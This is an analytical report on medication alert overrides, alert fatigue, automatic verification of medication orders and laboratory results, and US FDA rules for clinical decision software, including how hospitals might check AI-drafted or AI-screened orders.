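An adverse drug event is an injury caused by a medication. Poly and colleagues report that reviewers in the table's 2016–2017 intensive care study found 16.5 possible or definite events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. The gap was widest for kidney warnings, with 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones.

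Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 more days in intensive care. This does not show that the overrides prolonged the stay, because patients who stay longer also have more time to suffer an event.

Harm appears much rarer in some other data. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes an earlier study of more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care, in which researchers identified seven adverse drug events. These events were also more likely after inappropriate overrides.

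The study of high-dose warnings by Wong and colleagues is weak evidence for this link, although it is often read as further support. It reports 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones, and describes the difference as highly significant. But these rates cover only orders that led to a patient receiving the drug, which happened with just 20 of the 159 inappropriate overrides. The 5.0 rate comes from a single event among those 20, which is too few to support a highly significant difference. If harm had been equally common in both groups, at least one of the study's 11 events would have fallen among those 20 by chance about 24% of the time.

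The other ten events followed overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate, which shows that reasonable decisions can still lead to harm. For example, one patient became lethargic on a dose of alprazolam, a sedative, that they had already been taking at home.

Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate orders (13%) reached patients, whereas patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides. At that higher rate, about 100 of the inappropriate orders would have reached patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves may have stopped the other 139. If so, prescribers could ignore good warnings with little consequence because someone still checked the order afterward, and a hospital that automated the pharmacist's check would lose some of that protection.

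### Measuring alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, meaning that clinicians see so many irrelevant warnings that they stop paying attention to the relevant ones. The idea is plausible, but researchers have rarely measured it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three of the 22 reported how many overrides were appropriate.

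Ray and colleagues point out that fatigue should make clinicians override every type of warning at similar rates. If clinicians mishandle one type in particular, they may be misjudging the risk it warns about, or the warning may be badly designed. Showing them fewer warnings would then do little good and could hide some that matter.

In data from Cho and colleagues, fatigue is hard to separate from other explanations for overrides. Prescribers who received more than 20 kidney warnings in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who received fewer. Fatigue could explain this difference, but so could the presence of kidney specialists, who see more of these warnings and have better reasons to override them. Twenty warnings in three years is also very few to cause fatigue, although these prescribers were receiving other types of warnings too.

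Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. The override rate can stay the same during such a fall. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 orders with warnings are wrong, and prescribers at first change 70 of the wrong orders and 30 good ones. A year later they change 40 wrong orders and 60 good ones. The override rate is 90% both times, but the share of wrong orders changed has dropped from 70% to 40%. Nobody has yet tested this measure, and it requires a baseline that few hospitals have collected.

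### What this implies for reviewing AI output

If a hospital requires a clinician to approve every AI-drafted order, experience with warnings suggests that the record of approvals will be poor evidence that clinicians paid attention. Prescribers at the Brigham responded to every high-dose warning but caught no more than 40% of the errors, even though the software had flagged the problem. Clinicians approving AI drafts often have no warning to direct them to an error. Errors may also be rarer among AI drafts than among flagged orders, which makes it harder to stay alert for them.

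The comparison has limits, because a prescriber who overrides a warning trusts their own order over the software, while one who approves an AI draft too quickly shows automation bias. Training people to be more skeptical of software might reduce hasty approvals but increase mistaken overrides. In both cases, though, the quickest click lets the order through.

The data also do not show that compulsory responses always fail. In the 2016–2017 intensive care study, prescribers overrode only 2% of the age warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that warnings improved prescribing in 58 of them, including 8 of the 13 randomized trials and 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Most of the 69 studies were of low quality.

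A high override rate doesn't prove that the orders were safe or that nobody needs to check them. The rate covers only orders that set off a warning, so it doesn't measure errors the software failed to flag. Some overrides were clearly wrong, and other staff may have prevented much of the harm they would have caused. A hospital still needs to check a random sample of orders to learn how often they are wrong.

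Making warnings harder to dismiss can cause problems too. The same review describes a randomized trial of a warning that was almost impossible to dismiss, against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers ended the trial early because some patients got a necessary antibiotic late and others had their warfarin stopped by accident.

### Removing and narrowing warnings

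Bakker found in a 2023 thesis, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care*, that 40% of the interactions assessed were not clinically relevant in intensive care. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues then ran the best test of showing fewer warnings, a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units with 9,887 patients, reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024). The units switched, in random order, from their existing arrangements to software that warned only of high-risk combinations. A national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists chose which warnings to keep, according to Medical Xpress's *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024).

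High-risk combinations fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Staff also monitored patients on these combinations better, and intensive care stays became shorter.

This is good evidence that a short list of warnings can work better than existing practice, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from removing warnings. Only five of the nine units had used interaction warnings before the trial, so the other four gained warnings, and the 12% figure averages over both changes. The main outcome also counts drug combinations, not injuries. The trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists adverse drug events and the override rate as planned outcomes, but the abstract gives no figures for either. The trial therefore leaves open whether any patient was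 harmed by a low-risk combination that no longer set off a warning.

Hospitals can often find the worst warnings quickly. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a Mayo Clinic program that examined about 1,500 kinds of interruptive alert, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April 2023 although nobody had changed the software. Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who considered the task outside their job. The team recommended sending the alert only to infection-control staff, but did not measure effects on patients.

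Judging by the Brigham data, high-dose warnings for insulin infusions may be a good place to start. Prescribers overrode 262 of these warnings, and reviewers judged every override appropriate. By the rule of three, no more than about 1.1% of such overrides are likely to be inappropriate. Wong and colleagues recommend starting with the 89 drugs for which every override was appropriate, but many of these drugs had few overrides. Morphine had only 15, so the true share of inappropriate overrides could be as high as 18%.

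Removing the warning altogether would be unwise, even for insulin. Fifteen of the 1,418 overrides in the study involved apparent typing errors, such as an extra zero. A higher limit would remove most false alarms and still catch a tenfold overdose. Wong and colleagues cite a hospital where two doctors set two limits for each of the 100 most commonly prescribed drugs, one at the highest dose anyone would reasonably prescribe and one at a dose nobody should ever give.

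Few hospitals could measure harm from such a change on their own. At the Brigham, 1.3 of every 100 appropriate overrides led to an adverse drug event. If that rate held for all flagged orders that reach patients, researchers would need to follow roughly 6,000 orders with the warning and 6,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase, to about 2 in 100. The Brigham's six units produced about 100 such orders a month, so a study there would take about ten years. Twenty hospitals with the same number of orders could do it in about six months, or somewhat longer if they switched one after another as the Dutch units did.

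## Automatic verification of medication orders and laboratory results

Most of the inappropriate high-dose orders at the Brigham never reached a patient, possibly because someone stopped them after the prescriber dismissed the warning. In US hospitals, that person is often the pharmacist who verifies the order. Many hospitals already let software verify some orders without a pharmacist, but few studies have measured how many errors this lets through. Laboratories have a stronger case for releasing results automatically, because they can keep testing their instruments on samples with known values.

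### What pharmacists must check

In *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, tells hospital inspectors what the pharmacist's check should cover. The pharmacist should check whether the treatment suits the patient, whether it duplicates another drug, and whether the drug, dose, frequency and route are right. The pharmacist should also look for allergies, other reasons the patient should not take the drug, and interactions with other drugs, food, laboratory tests and diseases. The pharmacist resolves any concerns with the prescriber and records the outcome.

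CMS's instructions call for a pharmacist to review every order before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. The regulation behind them is much less specific, requiring hospitals to control and distribute drugs according to standards of practice and federal and state law. CMS could therefore probably allow more automation by rewriting its instructions, but hospitals would still have to follow state pharmacy rules.

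Under the Joint Commission's guidance *Medication Dispensing*, last reviewed in 2022, a hospital may not pick certain types of drug and let software verify them. There are two exceptions. Staff can skip the pharmacist's review if waiting for it could harm the patient, but the hospital must make sure they do this only in urgent cases, not for convenience. A hospital can also consider automatic verification where a licensed practitioner orders, prepares and gives the drug in person, as often happens in emergency departments.

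Accreditation rules already allow spot-checking in some of these situations. Nurses can sometimes take a drug from a locked dispensing cabinet before a pharmacist has verified the order. The Joint Commission requires hospitals to decide which of these removals they will review and how often, but does not require them to review every one. When a practitioner orders, prepares and gives a drug in person, Joint Commission guidance for behavioral health care does not require a pharmacist to review the order afterward and suggests checking a random sample of such orders instead.

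*Joint Commission allows 48-hour pharmacist review* reports that from January 2007 the Joint Commission let pharmacists review emergency department orders up to 48 hours afterwards, because managers had complained that reviewing urgent orders in advance was impractical. The Commission suspended the change after 14 weeks, according to Relias Media's *What surveyors want to see for review of med orders*. One Chicago hospital responded by connecting its dispensing cabinets to the pharmacy, so that nurses could normally take out only verified drugs.

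*Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) compares US practice with that of Helsinki University Hospital, where pharmacists review much less. They verify only certain orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, and only in some units and on weekdays. Nurses can give a drug before a pharmacist verifies the order. However, the hospital has begun to introduce review before drugs are given, and the paper does not compare how often medication errors harm patients in the two countries. It is therefore little help in deciding whether US hospitals could safely review less.

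### Errors that pharmacists catch and miss

Over six weeks in early 2019, pharmacists at 11 US hospitals recorded 7,187 prescribing errors they had caught while verifying orders, according to Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021). Reviewers judged that 175 of these errors (2.4%) could have been life-threatening and another 3,349 (46.6%) could have caused serious harm. In one case, a prescriber who meant to order 16 units of insulin ordered 16 units per kilogram of body weight, or 984 units. In another, a prescriber ordered the blood thinner heparin for a 95-year-old who was bleeding and already taking warfarin, another blood thinner, at home.

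Wrong doses, rates or frequencies made up 32% of the errors, duplicate treatments 20% and wrong timing 13%. The median hospital recorded 39 errors per 1,000 patient-days, but the range was 4 to 87. Prescribers at one hospital are unlikely to make 20 times as many errors as those at another, so some of the difference probably comes from how carefully pharmacists looked for errors and how often they recorded them, since recording was voluntary. The study also did not count the errors that pharmacists missed.

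A study at a large Houston hospital did try to count those. Pharmacy Times reports that its researchers found 92 errors in 1,887,751 orders that pharmacists had verified, or 4.87 per 100,000. A hospital committee judged that about two of the 92 had harmed a patient. Errors became more common as the workload grew:

| Orders verified per shift | Errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 |
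| More than 400 | 11.11 |

Errors more than tripled between the first two rows while the workload only about doubled, a larger increase than the extra orders alone would explain. Pharmacists might therefore catch more of the errors in the remaining orders if automatic verification took routine ones out of the queue.

The figure of 4.87 per 100,000 is almost certainly far too low, because it relies on staff to report errors voluntarily. Staff may not notice an error, may not have time to report it, or may fear punishment for themselves or a colleague. Grasso, Genest and colleagues measured this underreporting in *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*. For 31 patients at a psychiatric hospital in Maine, a review team and the staff who dispensed drugs found 2,194 medication errors. Staff had reported nine through the usual system, a ratio of 244 to 1. The paper cites two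 studies from other hospitals with ratios of 81 to 1 and about 1,000 to 1.

These ratios come from older studies and cover every stage from prescribing to giving the drug, so they may not apply to verification. If they did, the true error rate in Houston would be between 0.4% and 4.9% of orders. At the Mayo Clinic, pharmacists changed or stopped about 2% of the orders in the study described below. If each of those changes counts as a caught error, combining the two rates gives a catch rate between 29% and 84%. Using only the reported errors would give 99.8%.

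AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of pharmacists on medication errors in an emergency department* (2008) provides some more direct evidence that the check works. It summarizes a study in which review by pharmacists beforehand made errors 66% less likely. The check does not prevent every problem, though. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that inspectors still find active orders with duplications or ambiguities at hospitals whose policies require pharmacists to resolve them.

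Grasso and colleagues suggest that hospitals could have a team periodically check a sample of records, which would cost less than continuous review and show how many errors voluntary reports miss. Hospitals would benefit from this whether or not they automate anything.

### The Mayo Clinic simulation

The most informative study of automatic verification ran silently at Mayo Clinic hospitals in several states for five days in April 2022. In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues describe how a team of pharmacists chose ten of the 20 drugs whose orders they verified most often. Most of the ten were routine, but the team included some riskier ones to test the limits of the system.

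The team then wrote rules for each drug covering the dose, form, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory values, duplicates, interactions and other reasons not to give it. The rules also excluded high-risk patients, for example by age or weight. For ondansetron, a drug for nausea, the software checked for a heart tracing from the past seven days with a QTc interval above 475 milliseconds. A long QTc interval means the heart is slow to reset between beats, and ondansetron can lengthen the interval further and set off a dangerous rhythm.

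Pharmacists verified orders as usual and could not see what the software had decided. The researchers counted an order as changed if the pharmacist rejected or modified it, or if anyone discontinued it after the pharmacist had seen it but before verification. They left out children and some departments, which gave 13,404 orders:

| | Pharmacist approved as written | Changed or stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
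| Passed by the rules | 7,388 | 105 | 7,493 |
| Held by the rules | 5,745 | 166 | 5,911 |
| Total | 13,133 | 271 | 13,404 |

The paper reports that pharmacists approved 98.6% of the orders that passed the rules (7,388 of 7,493), compared with 98.0% of all orders. The rules let through 105 orders that pharmacists changed, while selecting the same number of orders at random would have let through about 151.

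The rules held 61% of the orders that pharmacists changed, but they also held 44% of all orders. Ojha and colleagues intended the rules to be strict, since a held order would simply go to a pharmacist. The low share of orders passed is therefore less concerning than the small difference in how often pharmacists changed held and passed orders.

The result varied a great deal from drug to drug:

| Drug | Passed by the rules | Share of these changed | Held by the rules | Share of these changed |
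|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium chloride | 546 | 0.2% | 1,345 | 2.2% |
| Naloxone (opioid antidote) | 1,067 | 0.1% | 221 | 2.3% |
| Ondansetron (nausea) | 976 | 0.8% | 920 | 2.3% |
| Haloperidol (antipsychotic) | 94 | 2.1% | 390 | 4.1% |
| Diphenhydramine (antihistamine) | 72 | 1.4% | 278 | 3.2% |
| Pantoprazole (stomach acid) | 611 | 4.3% | 472 | 5.7% |
| Acetaminophen (pain and fever) | 1,378 | 3.6% | 1,366 | 3.8% |
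| Polyethylene glycol (laxative) | 1,072 | 1.0% | 437 | 0.9% |
| Senna-docusate (laxative) | 1,034 | 0.5% | 215 | 0.5% |
| Bisacodyl (laxative) | 643 | 0% | 267 | 0.4% |

The rules worked best for potassium chloride, holding 30 of the 31 orders that pharmacists changed. They passed 546 orders, of which pharmacists changed one, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of changes among passed orders is about 0.9%. An overdose of potassium can stop the heart, so this is too little evidence to remove the pharmacist. For acetaminophen, polyethylene glycol and senna-docusate, the rules were hardly better than chance at predicting which orders pharmacists would change.

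### What the pharmacists changed

Whether the rules were safe depends on what the 105 changes were. Thirteen of the orders had two changes each, which makes 118 in all:

| Change to an order that had passed the rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Different schedule | 51 |
| Duplicate order removed | 19 |
| Prescriber discontinued the order before verification | 14 |
| Different dispensing location | 9 |
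| Different product, such as a tablet instead of a capsule | 7 |
| Lower dose of acetaminophen | 6 |
| Concern about a laboratory value or heart tracing | 5 |
| Pharmacist stopped the order without a documented reason | 5 |
| Patient turned out not to take the drug | 1 |
| Higher dose of pantoprazole | 1 |

Most of these look harmless. The schedule changes included moving pantoprazole to before meals and replacing "every six hours" with "four times a day" so that patients got more of their doses in the daytime. The software detected all 19 duplicates, but it passed one order in each pair and held the other, and the pharmacist kept the one it held. In real use, the held order would have gone to a pharmacist, who could have seen that the first had already passed.

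Excluding the duplicates and the changes of schedule, location and product leaves 32 changes. Automation could also remove the time prescribers have to reconsider an order while it waits for a pharmacist. If software had immediately approved the 14 orders that prescribers discontinued themselves, nurses might have given some of the drugs before the prescribers cancelled them.

The most worrying changes were among the five about laboratory values or heart tracings. In most of these, the pharmacist seemed to be relying on a QTc result that was more than a week old or not yet final. In two, the software failed to identify unconfirmed QTc results. Two in 7,493 orders is 2.7 per 10,000, with a 95% upper limit of about 8. But that total includes drugs such as laxatives, for which a long QTc interval doesn't matter. If both orders were for ondansetron or haloperidol, the drugs on the list with the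 best-known effect on the interval, the rate was 2 in 1,070, or about 19 per 10,000, with an upper limit of about 60.

Ojha and colleagues found no change that suggested a significant safety concern. That seems fair, but the study team was judging its own rules and could not always tell why a pharmacist had changed an order. The finding also applies only to these ten drugs, and a delay that does little harm with a laxative can kill a patient with sepsis who needs an antibiotic. At the 11 hospitals studied by Cabri and colleagues, reviewers judged that 573 of 960 timing errors could have caused serious harm and six could have been life-threatening. Most of those hospitals had their highest error rates with drugs for infections, for the heart and circulation, and for blood clotting. None of the ten Mayo drugs belongs to these groups.

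The pharmacists' reviews are also an imperfect standard. They spent 10 seconds or less on half of the orders, and four seconds or less on a quarter. Nobody can check a dose, allergies, kidney function and interactions from scratch in four seconds, although a pharmacist who already knows the patient may not need to. Some pharmacists looked at QTc results from months earlier, while the rules used a seven-day limit.

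The comparison therefore cannot reveal errors among the 7,388 orders that both the pharmacist and the rules approved. It also does not show how many of the 5,745 orders that only the rules held contained an error that the pharmacist overlooked. To find out, independent reviewers would need to check a random sample from each of the four groups in the first Mayo table, without knowing which group an order came from.

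### Whether the checks were worth the time

The researchers estimated that automatically verifying these orders would free 28.7 hours of pharmacists' time a week across Mayo's hospitals. That is about 10 hours saved for each of the two orders with unconfirmed QTc results, or about 40 minutes for each of the 32 more substantial changes.

The break-even condition from earlier gives a rough idea of whether that is a good trade. Cabri and colleagues valued catching an error that could cause serious or life-threatening harm at $248, assuming that 2.6% of such errors would have led to an injury costing $9,568. Reviewing the 7,493 passed orders at 10 seconds each would take about 21 hours. If a pharmacist costs $75 an hour, that would cost about $1,560, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they caught seven potentially serious errors. Of the 32 changes, only the two QTc cases clearly look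 potentially serious, but some of the others could be too.

This calculation probably understates the case for automation, because some reviews take much longer than 10 seconds, which raises the average cost. However, it also leaves out the work of keeping the rules up to date, which counts against automation. Each drug took only one to three hours to program, but Ojha and colleagues consider upkeep of the underlying clinical guidance the biggest challenge. When medical practice changes, someone has to notice, assess the new guideline and ask for the rule to be rewritten.

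A hospital could have pharmacists check a random 5% of the orders that the rules pass. At Mayo's volume, the rules would pass about 10,500 orders a week. Checking the sample would take about an hour and a half a week, and the hospital would keep more than 90% of the time saved. Bisacodyl would be a sensible drug to start with because an error would rarely do lasting harm and pharmacists changed none of its 643 passed orders, which puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the rate of changes.

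### Hospitals that already verify orders automatically

About 62% of US hospitals automatically verified at least some medication orders, according to a 2019 survey cited in Babcock and Nelson's *Analysis of Auto-Verified Medication Orders*. The paper describes the system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, which always approves certain items, including contrast agents for scans, unchanged dialysis orders and infant formula, as well as drugs stocked in selected areas such as the emergency department. The system sends an order to a pharmacist if the order triggers a high-importance warning or involves a drug on an exclusion list, which includes antibiotics that act on the whole body.

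In September 2021, 401 warnings stopped orders from going through automatically. Nearly half (187) were about allergies, and 88 were about duplicate orders. Many of these were probably false alarms, as allergy warnings often are. False alarms matter less here because each one takes only a few seconds of a pharmacist's time.

Vanderbilt's results are encouraging but provide almost no evidence about safety. Babcock and Nelson found no automatically verified order that a prescriber had retracted and then placed again, a pattern that often means the first order was for the wrong patient. But their preliminary table lists only 16 automatically verified doses, and finding no errors among 16 doses is compatible with an error rate of up to 17%. Checking for retracted orders also provides little information about wrong doses or missed interactions. Automatic verification saved pharmacists an estimated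 total of just over half an hour in the month.

Emergency departments use automatic verification on a much larger scale. At one children's emergency department, about 32,000 of more than 46,000 orders in a year bypassed the pharmacist, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Retrospective review for medication dose errors in pediatric emergency department medication orders* (2020). Children's orders are hard to verify automatically because the right dose depends on weight and a misplaced decimal point can produce a tenfold overdose. At an error rate of 0.1%, about 32 wrong orders a year would bypass the pharmacist.

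Researchers have begun to compare orders with and without a pharmacist's review. *Auto verification resulting in medication errors in the emergency department*, a 2025 conference abstract, notes that few studies have evaluated safety and sets out to compare error rates at several sites, using 2023 orders for antibiotics and blood thinners. *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* describes a health system that limited automatic verification and is counting safety events with the antibiotic ceftriaxone, such as duplicates and wrong doses, before and after the change. Both studies cover drugs for which mistakes could matter, so they should be more useful than further studies of low-risk drugs such as laxatives.

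Qin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders*, describe software at a hospital in Chengdu, China, that screens about 2.1 million order tasks a year. It automatically blocks orders with certain errors in route and frequency and returns them to the doctor. For many other warnings, the doctor can ask a pharmacist to decide. A pharmacist also does a final check of all orders at dispensing, and each month clinical pharmacists review about 3,000 hospital records, covering selected operations and closely monitored drugs.

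The share of tasks that the software flagged fell from 26% in 2022 to under 4% in 2024, and the share of acceptable orders rose from 76% to 98%. Both figures come from the software itself, and over the same period staff were customizing its rules, about 90,000 of them by the end of 2024, partly to remove false alarms. The number of flagged tasks that doctors modified fell from about 47,000 to 25,000. Better prescribing could explain this drop, since the hospital trained its doctors and penalized bad orders. But looser rules would also produce it, and the study has no independent count of errors or injuries to distinguish between the two explanations.

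### A trial that could settle the question

Where the law allows it, a hospital could run a much better test. The software would immediately approve a random half of the orders that pass its rules and send the other half to pharmacists as usual. Independent reviewers would later read the charts, without knowing which orders a pharmacist had seen, and count the errors that reached patients.

If pharmacists reduced such errors from 0.4% to 0.1% of passed orders, the trial would need about 4,300 orders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 0.4% is about the rate of the 32 more substantial changes at Mayo, whose hospitals would produce enough orders for the trial in less than a week. Reading 8,600 charts at five minutes each would take about 720 hours, as much time as automation might save in six months.

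Injuries are harder to measure because they are much rarer. To detect whether automatic verification doubled them from 1 to 2 in 10,000 orders, the trial would need about 235,000 orders in each group. Collecting these would take about 45 weeks even at Mayo's volume, so smaller hospitals would need to pool their data.

Hospitals could start by studying orders that already skip pharmacist review under existing exceptions. A random sample of a few thousand such orders from emergency departments would give a usable error rate without removing a check from any patient's order.

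### What AI could add to fixed rules

The systems at Mayo, Vanderbilt and Chengdu all follow rules that people wrote, so they can use only information recorded in a form the rules can use. Ojha and colleagues acknowledge that pharmacists are good at noticing broader concerns that are not recorded that way. A language model could also read the notes, and might detect that a patient stopped taking a drug last month or that the doctor's plan calls for a different dose from the one ordered.

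The safest way to use such a model would be to have it hold some of the orders that the rules would pass. Pharmacists would still review every order the rules held, so the model would only add reviews. At Mayo, pharmacists would have to read 234 passed orders, on average, to find one of the 32 substantial changes. If a model held 5% of the passed orders and these included half of the 32, pharmacists would find one in about every 23 orders they read. The figures for the model are invented, but a hospital could measure the real ones by running it silently, as Mayo did with its rules.

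Replacing the rules with a model would require much stronger evidence, because a pharmacist can read a rule, see why it passed an order and correct it, while a model's reasons are harder to inspect. A hospital might also be tempted to relax the rules once the model seemed to work well, but it would then need to test the rules and model together again from the beginning.

### How laboratories release results automatically

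Laboratory autoverification also uses fixed rules, but each decision is narrower. Suppose an analyzer measures a patient's potassium at 4.3 millimoles per liter. Before releasing the result, the software typically makes four checks:

1. Control samples, which contain a known amount of potassium, must recently have given the right answer.
2. The analyzer must not have flagged a problem with the blood sample, such as a clot, too little blood or burst red cells. Burst cells leak potassium and make the result falsely high.
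3. The result must fall within set limits. A dangerously high result, such as 6.8, goes to a technologist, who checks it and alerts the doctor or nurse.
4. The result must not differ too much from the patient's previous one. Laboratories call this a delta check. A rise from 4.1 to 4.3 would pass, but a rise to 5.9 might not.

If a result fails any of these checks, the software holds it for a technologist, who may rerun the sample, look for contamination or request a new blood draw.

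The limits mainly determine how many results the software releases. A normal range usually covers 95% of healthy people. If a laboratory released a panel of ten independent tests only when every result was normal, it would hold 40% of the panels from healthy people for review (1 − 0.95^10). It would hold far more from hospital patients, who often have abnormal results for obvious reasons. Laboratories therefore tend to set wider limits and rely on the delta check to catch unexpected changes. Wider limits save more work but let more wrong results through, so a release rate means little unless the laboratory also reports how many released results were wrong.

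The rules are weakest when the measurement is right but the blood came from someone else. Suppose a nurse labels one patient's tube with another patient's name. If the first patient's potassium is 4.0 and the second patient's last result was 4.2, the new result passes all four checks. Potassium differs little between most people, so a delta check on potassium will miss many such mix-ups. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is more useful because it is fairly steady in one person but varies widely between people. A change from 0.8 to 3.1 milligrams per deciliter overnight would be a strong reason to suspect a mislabeled tube.

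Spot-checking can also miss mislabeled tubes. If technologists rerun some released tubes, they will find faults in the analyzer, but a mislabeled tube will give the same result again. To estimate how often mix-ups occur, the laboratory would have to draw fresh blood from some patients or compare several of their results with earlier ones.

The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many US laboratories, requires the laboratory director to approve autoverification. Staff must test the rules before use and again after any change that could affect them, and the laboratory must be able to suspend automatic release quickly. A failed control sample can halt the release of every result for that test until someone finds the cause, which is close to the rule a hospital would need for returning AI decisions to full review.

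Pharmacies have no equivalent of the control sample, but they could create one. A hospital could add orders with known errors, written for fictitious patients, to the pharmacists' queue and count how many they stop, with a safeguard to keep the drugs from being dispensed. If pharmacists stopped 14 of 20, their estimated catch rate would be 70%, although with so few orders the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The hospital could use the same orders to test the software every day and after every update. If the software passed even one dangerous order, that would be reason enough to send all orders back to the pharmacists.

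## US device rules and the ranking of AI agents by risk

Mayo's pharmacists wrote their own rules and could test them on their own orders. A hospital that buys AI from a vendor relies more on the vendor's testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence some vendors must produce before they can sell. This applies only to software that counts as a medical device, and the FDA seldom specifies how many outputs a hospital should check.

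### Device classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk:

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual controls | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low | Elastic bandage | General controls, such as registering the product, labeling it accurately and reporting injuries | Usually no FDA review before sale |
| II | Moderate | Infusion pump | General controls, plus special controls for that type of device, such as particular tests or warnings | Premarket notification, known as 510(k) |
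| III | High | Pacemaker | General controls, plus any conditions the FDA attaches to its approval | Premarket approval, usually with clinical trials |

For a 510(k), the manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which often takes no new clinical trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them by this route. A manufacturer with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has nothing to compare it with, so it files a De Novo request instead. If the FDA grants the request, later products can claim equivalence to that device.

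A device's class describes the product's risk and the controls on its manufacturer, but does not set how many outputs a hospital must review. Class II includes both software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist who still reads every image and a test for eye disease that gives its result with no specialist involved. The FDA authorized a different intended use for each product, so a hospital deciding how much to check should start with the intended use.

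### A class II device that works without a specialist

The eye test is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized through the De Novo route in April 2018. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. Staff in a primary care office photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no result.

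*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where staff new to retinal photography ran the test after brief training. Each patient also had more detailed photographs and a cross-sectional scan of the retina, which expert readers graded without seeing the software's result.

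The researchers could compare the two for 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). After correcting for how they had recruited patients, Abràmoff and colleagues reported 87.2% and 90.7%, above their preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the 87.2% figure ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could still be somewhat below the 85% target.

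This is much better evidence than a record of how often clinicians corrected the software. Every patient was due to have the better test regardless of the software's decision, so the researchers could count its misses directly. The Mayo simulation had no comparable standard against which to check the software.

The trial also gives a clinic a baseline for spot-checks. If 10% of its patients have more than mild retinopathy, the software should miss about 13 of every 1,000 people tested, or roughly one in 65 negative results. An eye specialist who re-examined 650 patients with negative results should find about 10 missed cases. Finding 20 would be hard to explain by chance. Rereading the same photographs would be cheaper, but it could miss cases visible only on the more detailed scan.

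The evidence does not extend far beyond the people in the trial. The trial did not include patients with known retinopathy, so a hospital that used the software to monitor them would have no comparable figures.

### Decision support outside device law

Much hospital software never receives a class, because Congress removed it from the legal definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Clinical decision support qualifies if it meets all four of these criteria:

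1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
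4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

The retinal test fails the first criterion because it analyzes images. Advice sent straight to patients fails the third. Many of the medication warnings described earlier can meet all four. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists drug-interaction notices and order sets tailored to a clinician's patients among the FDA's examples of exempt functions.

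In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the third criterion. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave one specific answer, instead of a list of options, as a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, from the FDA Law Blog, explains that a single answer still fails the criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this approach, which the FDA calls enforcement discretion, the agency does not expect makers to apply for review of their products or even register them (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the example of software that suggests a particular approved drug for a clinician to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and history.

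The change makes sense when there is only one good option, since adding worse ones would help nobody. But a vendor will usually be the first to judge whether there is only one. A single suggestion is also easier to accept without thinking than a list the clinician has to choose from.

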